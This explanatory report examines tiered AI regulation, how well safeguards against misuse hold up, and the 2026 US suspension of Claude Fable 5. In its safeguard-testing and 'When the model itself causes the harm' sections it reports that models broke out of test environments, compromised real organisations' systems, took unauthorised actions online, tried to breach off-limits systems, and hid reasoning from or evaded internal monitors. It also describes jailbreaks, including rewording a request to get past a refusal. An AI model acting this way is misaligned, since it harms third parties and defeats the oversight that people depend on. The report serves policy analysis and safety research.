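# Regulating AI models by tier: can law separate safe models from unsafe ones?

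## What does a law have to decide when it calls an AI model safe or unsafe?

Tiered regulation exempts most AI models from special rules, puts extra duties on the companies that build the most capable ones, and lets a public authority stop a release it judges too dangerous. California and New York have enacted duties of this kind. Several members of Congress and at least one leading AI company now want to add the power to stop a release. That power requires the law to distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones, which is hard because no developer has shown that its protections against misuse are unbreakable.

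### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the model could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The white paper, by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, uses "could" because many of the rules it proposes would apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such abilities.

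Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Toward a Federal Framework* that weights scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run it.

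Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers, and users send requests through a chat page or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts, add protections or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Weights can also spread without the developer's permission. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week, Anderljung and colleagues note, users had posted the files on several websites. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind models with unpublished weights in ability.

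### Who has duties, and which models may go out

A tiered law contains two tests that public debate often treats as one. The coverage threshold determines which models or companies the law applies to, and the release test determines whether a developer may deploy a covered model.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal addressed mainly to the US federal government by the company that develops the Claude models, uses training compute and company finances to identify developers whose models deserve a closer look, without implying that those models are dangerous. It would cover a developer that builds models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training compute, and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models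 for catastrophic risks, publish a summary of the results, bring in an independent evaluator and guard their model weights against theft.

Under one option in the framework, the release test comes after deployment. A government agency could act if an assessment finds that a company's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency could fine the company, bar it from further deployments until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

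Suppose one company meets both coverage conditions and trains two assistants, each with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The first reads and summarises biology papers as well as a person does but doesn't generate new ideas. The second can design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture without human help, and the company has found no reliable way to prevent this. The law covers both assistants, but the company may release the first, while the regulator blocks the second. These examples come from Anderljung and colleagues, who matched four possible findings about a model with four rules for deploying it.

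| Finding about the model | Example | Deployment rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Chatbot that answers elementary-school and some high-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature but cannot generate new insights | Release with careful monitoring and limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties |
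| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Assistant that helps create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict pathogens that evade them | Release behind the best available safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | Assistant that can design pandemic pathogens and order their manufacture | No release; protect the weights from theft and consider deleting them |

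A coverage threshold can also miss a dangerous system. Researchers once used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems outside their definition of a frontier model. They think more targeted laws should deal with people who build a dangerous tool on purpose.

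### From licensing to transparency and back to blocking

Most of the present argument already appears in the 2023 white paper, which described three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. The paper said that hostile users had already found ways around the refusals that developers train into models, and that whether anyone could reliably prevent misuse remained an open technical question. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, possibly including a government licence to deploy a frontier model, though it said licensing would be excessive for the models of the day. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called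 readers' suspicion of bias "healthy".

OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, but the idea then lost support. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the most demanding state bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024. The laws that passed in 2025, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, demand much less. CSIS says they make developers disclose the basic steps they take to prevent catastrophic harm. Both laws have a coverage threshold, but they rely mainly on disclosure rather than a release test.

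The debate shifted again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of a model named Mythos that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but its June order made the review voluntary. On June 10 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this idea as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. On June 12 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend a newly released model, Claude Fable 5.

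Congress took up the idea within months. By September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have that power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills or drafts included it by December 4. None of them is law.

### Which dangers count

A release test has to name the harms it concerns, or a regulator could block a model over anything. Anthropic's proposal lists four, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains briefly:

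- **Biological weapons.** A model could make it cheaper and easier for an attacker to develop a dangerous virus, using the same abilities that speed up drug discovery.
- **Cyberattack.** A model that finds software flaws at large scale can help defenders repair them, or help attackers break into hospitals and power grids.
- **Loss of control.** A model could act outside its developer's control, and people could find it hard to stop.
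- **Automated AI research.** AI systems that take over the work of building better AI systems could amplify the other dangers.

Laws and proposals differ on which of these dangers they cover. All the US state bills that CSIS compared cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most add loss of control. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, as the first bill to address automated research directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. The list of dangers also varies with time and place. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave highly persuasive disinformation as an example of a dangerous capability. Anthropic's four categories omit it, but European rules still include large-scale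 manipulation.

### Three things that can be unsafe

People who call a model unsafe may be judging different things. One is the model's raw capability, meaning what the weights can do with every protection removed. Another is the model together with its safeguards, which are measures that keep it from causing harm in use. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, and adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it judges harmful. The broadest is a particular deployment, which includes the safeguards as well as who has access, for what purpose and under whose supervision.

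Two Anthropic products show how far the answers can diverge. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Giving it to everyone with no protections would be reckless. Anthropic released it to the general public as Fable 5, behind strong classifiers, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Mythos 5 is the more dangerous product if one considers only the model and its safeguards, but its deployment may still be acceptable because its users are few and known. Anthropic made that judgement about its own product, but the US government later approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

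Researchers disagree about where in this sequence safety belongs. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted much of this but argued that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observed that engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather, whereas work on frontier AI typically looks at dangers that do not depend on any one application.

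A rule about raw capability would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike and could keep both from people who would use them well. It is comparatively easy to apply, though, because testers can examine the model once. Many safety policies set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a release test. A rule about deployment is based on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are counted. It fits the harm better, but a regulator has to repeat the assessment whenever the company loosens a safeguard or admits new users. For open-weight models the three objects are nearly the same, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and choose the use.

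### How to count a jailbreak

People can defeat a model's safeguards, which is a problem for any test that gives credit for them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as an answer about a particular flaw in one program, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours, such as help with cyberattacks in general.

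If the law treated a model as unsafe whenever anyone found a jailbreak of any kind, no capable model would pass. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they have ten attempts. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Developers have an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government testers' results support its premise.

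If jailbreaks never counted, a regulator would measure only how the model behaves with users who accept a refusal. The pathogen-designing assistant described above would pass as soon as its developer trained it to refuse. Such a test would be meaningless, because a developer could pass it without making a determined attacker's work any harder.

A workable standard has to lie somewhere between these, and it could measure the strength of a model's safeguards, which varies greatly. UK AISI jailbroke two models released six months apart, but for some kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other. A regulator could also weigh how much a jailbreak unlocks and its marginal risk, which is what it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Anderljung and colleagues make this comparison when they say a capability should count as dangerous only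 if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm.

Existing formulas aim at this middle ground. The 2023 paper proposes keeping a model off the market when its developer cannot reduce severe risks "with sufficiently high confidence", and Anthropic's framework would let an agency act on a "significant risk" that remains after safeguards. A stricter formula would set a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Without such a limit, two regulators could apply the same words to the same test results and reach opposite decisions about a model.

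## How reliable are the safeguards on AI models?

Developers that sell access to a dangerous model use several safeguards. They know each one is imperfect and expect an attacker who gets past one to face another. Engineers call this defence in depth. How well it works depends on how often each safeguard fails and whether the safeguards fail on the same requests.

### How the layers work

The first safeguard on a hosted model is its training, in which the developer teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a company's network. With no other safeguard running, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, responded safely to 94.3% of test prompts about severe biological misuse, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Refusal training is less effective against people who look for ways around it. In a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks,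 Sol refused 59% of requests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, which check the request and then the answer as the model writes it. Running a capable classifier on every message takes a lot of computing power, so developers screen all traffic with one that needs less and use a better one to check whatever the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. OpenAI's version can pause an answer partway through while a second check determines whether to block it. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead.

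Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as a user who keeps asking for different pieces of an attack. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, and may then restrict or ban them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered some of the requests.

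Checking past use of a model for misuse also requires someone to keep records, and many businesses want their AI supplier to keep none. Anthropic's compromise, announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*, is to store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls, where the customer does any human review by default. The company planned to phase this in from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which leaves little to search if one of them misuses the model.

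The last layer is restricted access. Developers reserve the most sensitive abilities for users whose identity and work they have checked, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. OpenAI runs similar programmes for security researchers and biologists, but still monitors these users and blocks the highest-risk requests.

### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. The developer chooses how suspicious an exchange must look before the classifier blocks it. A stricter threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

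Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, since a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may only get an answer to a harmless request.

A classifier that catches nearly all malicious requests can still block many harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Each day, it would let through about one malicious request and block about 100,000 harmless ones. The developer could loosen the classifier to block fewer harmless requests, or tighten it to catch more malicious ones.

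| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests that pass per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | About 10,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 1 | About 100,000 |
| Tighter | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1, or one every ten days | About 500,000 |

Moving from the looser to the middle setting blocks 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional malicious one it stops, and moving from the middle to the tighter setting blocks more than 440,000. Whether that is justified depends on what the malicious request could lead to. Blocking half a million people a day to stop a few fraudulent emails would be absurd, but it might be reasonable to do so to stop a request that could help start a pandemic.

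A single block is also poor evidence against a user. At the middle setting in the example, only about one blocked request in a thousand is malicious, because harmless requests greatly outnumber malicious ones.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting a very wide safety margin. It later rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and retrained the classifier. The company reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, while the new classifier still generally caught harmful content and research with both peaceful and military uses. If so, Anthropic improved the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Professional biologists gained little, however, because requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model.

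Safeguards can also block fewer requests because the developer permits more uses. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupted users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often than Fable 5's had, partly because Anthropic had decided to let the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities. A regulator would need to know how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive rule.

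A safeguard that covers a narrow subject can refuse very few requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alongside real traffic for a month. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000.

### What extra layers add

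Suppose a model has three layers of safeguards and each misses 10% of malicious requests. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those requests get past all three on average. If all three miss the same requests, 10% still get through and the second and third layers add nothing. At 100 malicious requests a day, about one would succeed every ten days in the first case, and ten would succeed every day in the second.

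Real systems fall between these extremes, and attackers push them towards the worse one, because jailbreaking means searching for a request that gets past every layer. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest how much failures can overlap. On a deliberately difficult set of cyber cases, its monitor caught 74.9% by checking the user's prompt and 79.8% by checking the model's output. If the two checks had failed independently, together they would have caught nearly 95%. OpenAI reports 80.6% overall, so if that figure counts every case that either check caught, the two checks missed mostly the same cases.

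Developers can reduce this overlap by building layers that work differently. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues compared a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity with classifiers that read only the conversation. Its errors were less correlated with those of the conversation classifiers, and pairing it with one of them stopped more attacks than pairing two conversation classifiers. However, adding layers can also increase false alarms. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests can together block almost 3%.

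The arithmetic so far is for an attacker who tries once. Someone with a 0.1% chance per attempt who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If account monitoring gets that person banned after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%, unless they can open new accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

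Serious harm may also require many answers in a row. OpenAI expects a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and finding a new jailbreak for each would soon become impractical. Most serious tests therefore look for a universal jailbreak, which works across requests.

### What testers have found

The longest public record of safeguard testing comes from UK AISI, whose staff pose as attackers with the companies' cooperation. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

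Experts took 10 minutes to break one of these systems for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to break another, including the time spent developing a new jailbreak. This was the 40-fold gap in effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) gave a similar contrast between subjects, with five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and UK AISI attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much effort developers put into their defences.

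Cunningham and colleagues published the most detailed test of classifiers. Anthropic paid outside testers to find jailbreaks that would make a model answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. It counted as universal if it worked for all eight.

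| Version of the defence | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that ordinary attackers would struggle, but weaker evidence about the exact rate, which would have doubled if testers had found one more flaw. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between rounds. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the second redesign, though they needed automated tools and much effort, so a system can still be breakable even if a bounty programme finds no flaws.

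Testers have also bypassed the safeguards on newer models. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Using the best one found, the model initially solved 10% of a set of cyber tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more. Its testers had unusual help, including the exact wording of OpenAI's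 policies and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the safeguards on four models with the same automated attacks. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

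UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 appear to conflict with FAR.AI's because the two groups tested different things. UK AISI used experts who could see how the defence reacted, and OpenAI was still changing the defence during the tests. FAR.AI used a fixed set of tools, held back some attacks and based its main figures on an attacker who makes little effort. It warns that an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

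### Why robustness has a price and a date

These results make more sense as measures of the effort needed to break a defence than as passes and failures. A defence that takes a specialist seven hours to break stops many people who could get past one that takes 10 minutes, even though both eventually fail. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff.

Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Other jailbreaks barely reduce performance. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on cyber tasks was 83.0% with the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search and 83.6% without it.

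Making one model's safeguards hard to break protects the public only if attackers cannot get similar help more easily elsewhere. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can try Grok 4.5. UK AISI adds that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time, so strong safeguards on today's leading models mainly delay misuse. Governments and companies can use the delay to repair software or prepare for attacks before the ability becomes cheap and widely available.

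The effort needed to break a model's safeguards changes, so a robustness result applies only to the version tested and the attacks known at the time. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test that leaves out such an attack cannot measure resistance to it, however many hours the testers spend. Developers also change the safeguards by fixing reported flaws or loosening a rule as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

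### When the model itself causes the harm

The safeguards described so far are mostly meant to stop people from misusing a model. Models can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and several did so in 2026 during tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its cyber tests had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic found that a configuration mistake had given them access. The company disclosed a fourth case in September. Its first automated search, covering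 141,000 test records, had missed the case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million records found no others.

Anthropic recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. UK AISI said the actions were directed at real people and organisations.

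The Anthropic and UK AISI tests ran without the models' usual cyber safeguards, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. Those incidents are therefore not evidence that the safeguards on released products fail. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though the company is judging its own product.

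The incidents do show a gap in any safety test that considers only misuse. The testers had set the models a legitimate exercise, and the harm came from how the models pursued it. A classifier designed to detect users' bad intentions might have nothing to flag in such a case.

OpenAI now treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers. To address unauthorised action, it trains models to stay within their instructions and runs monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also built a test in which a model facing a very hard or impossible task could try to break into off-limits systems. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, the outside code that other programs depend on, more often than earlier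 OpenAI models. OpenAI also found limits to its monitoring. Astra revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

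## What happened when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak?

In June 2026, the report of a single jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide for almost three weeks. US law had no test for whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify this. The government instead used export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries.

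### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday, June 9. A week earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the company had notified the government of the launch several times without hearing an objection. Government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak.

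On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on a way around those safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the White House by phone, according to Fortune (2026). According to the Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Anthropic left them running, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

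Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, with Fable 5 unavailable by about 10 p.m.

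People who defend computer systems lost access along with everyone else. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The most detailed outside account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her to review the report, but she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

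Moussouris described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model from an older Claude line on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

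Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and needs a test to confirm that the repair works. She argues that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, previously known flaws. Its fuller account on June 30 added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

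Officials described a far more serious jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos 5. If so, the public could have used Fable 5 as though it were Mythos 5.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's version better, but it leaves room for concern. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the safeguards appear to have failed at least once, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new. People feared that Fable 5 could find flaws that no other model could. The experiment showed that the trick could get past a refusal, but it used known and planted flaws, so it revealed little about whether the trick would expose that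 ability. Anthropic later concluded that it had not, but on June 12 officials had known about the bypass for less than a day.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restriction was necessary, and most of the officials who later gave reasons did so anonymously. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote under his own name that Amodei had refused a request to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call.

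These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. A White House official said in the same article that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the fullest on-the-record account in July. BIS is the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He added that other departments had not formally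 reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Less than a day passed between Amazon's first calls and the demand to withdraw the models, so any evaluation of the bypass must have been quick, though agencies could draw on their earlier work with Anthropic.

The government may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a suspicion that a China-linked organisation had gained access to Mythos, although it was unclear which organisation or how. That suspicion would help explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5 and why it chose export controls.

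### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Lutnick relied on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that could reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) said the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

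Export controls also require an export. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers and never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access.

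Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access to a model could amount to a slow transfer of its technology. Users can sometimes copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because the deemed-export rule already excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can take them apart to recover something like the original code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

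The legal tool was also a poor match for the danger, because it restricted access by nationality and a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the reported bypass while a French hospital's security team lost access.

### Was the government right to act?

The best case for the government starts with Anthropic's own warnings. When the company announced Mythos in April, it wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", a line that *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted on the night of the shutdown. Two months after the announcement, Amazon reported that people could get around the protections on the public version. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, the commentator mtslive gave the administration some benefit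 of the doubt because the information was urgent and Amazon, if anything, had reason to favour Anthropic.

Officials could not establish in a day how far the bypass went. It was reasonable to suspend the model first and investigate afterwards, because Anthropic can switch a hosted model back on, while a successful attack on a power grid could do permanent damage.

The government also had no suitable law. Its new review process was voluntary, and Congress had never given an agency the power to block an AI release. The Harvard Law Review essay considered economic sanctions as an alternative and found their legal basis even weaker, partly because sanctions law protects the exchange of informational materials. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White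 House's export controls on Anthropic*.

This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than the 18 days the order lasted. An investigation that follows a pause also needs a stated question, and the government had not published one. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick which standards and evidence he had used, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

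Anthropic also objected to the standard. It supported a legal power to block unsafe models, but warned that recalls over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An administration official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Under that rule, a jailbreak would be grounds for suspension only if the model was at least as capable as Mythos, so most of the industry could keep deploying models.

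The official's rule would only delay the problem Anthropic described. Every developer's safeguards can be broken, so each developer would face the same threat once its models reached the threshold. Nobody had published the threshold or how to measure it.

### How the dispute ended

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He had concluded that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 remained under control. The government therefore eased restrictions first on the version with weaker safeguards, which makes sense if it was judging the whole deployment.

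Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. Fable 5 returned the next day. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

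The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though not necessarily new techniques. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something close to this, since a request to fix code looks much the same whether or not the user has bad intentions.

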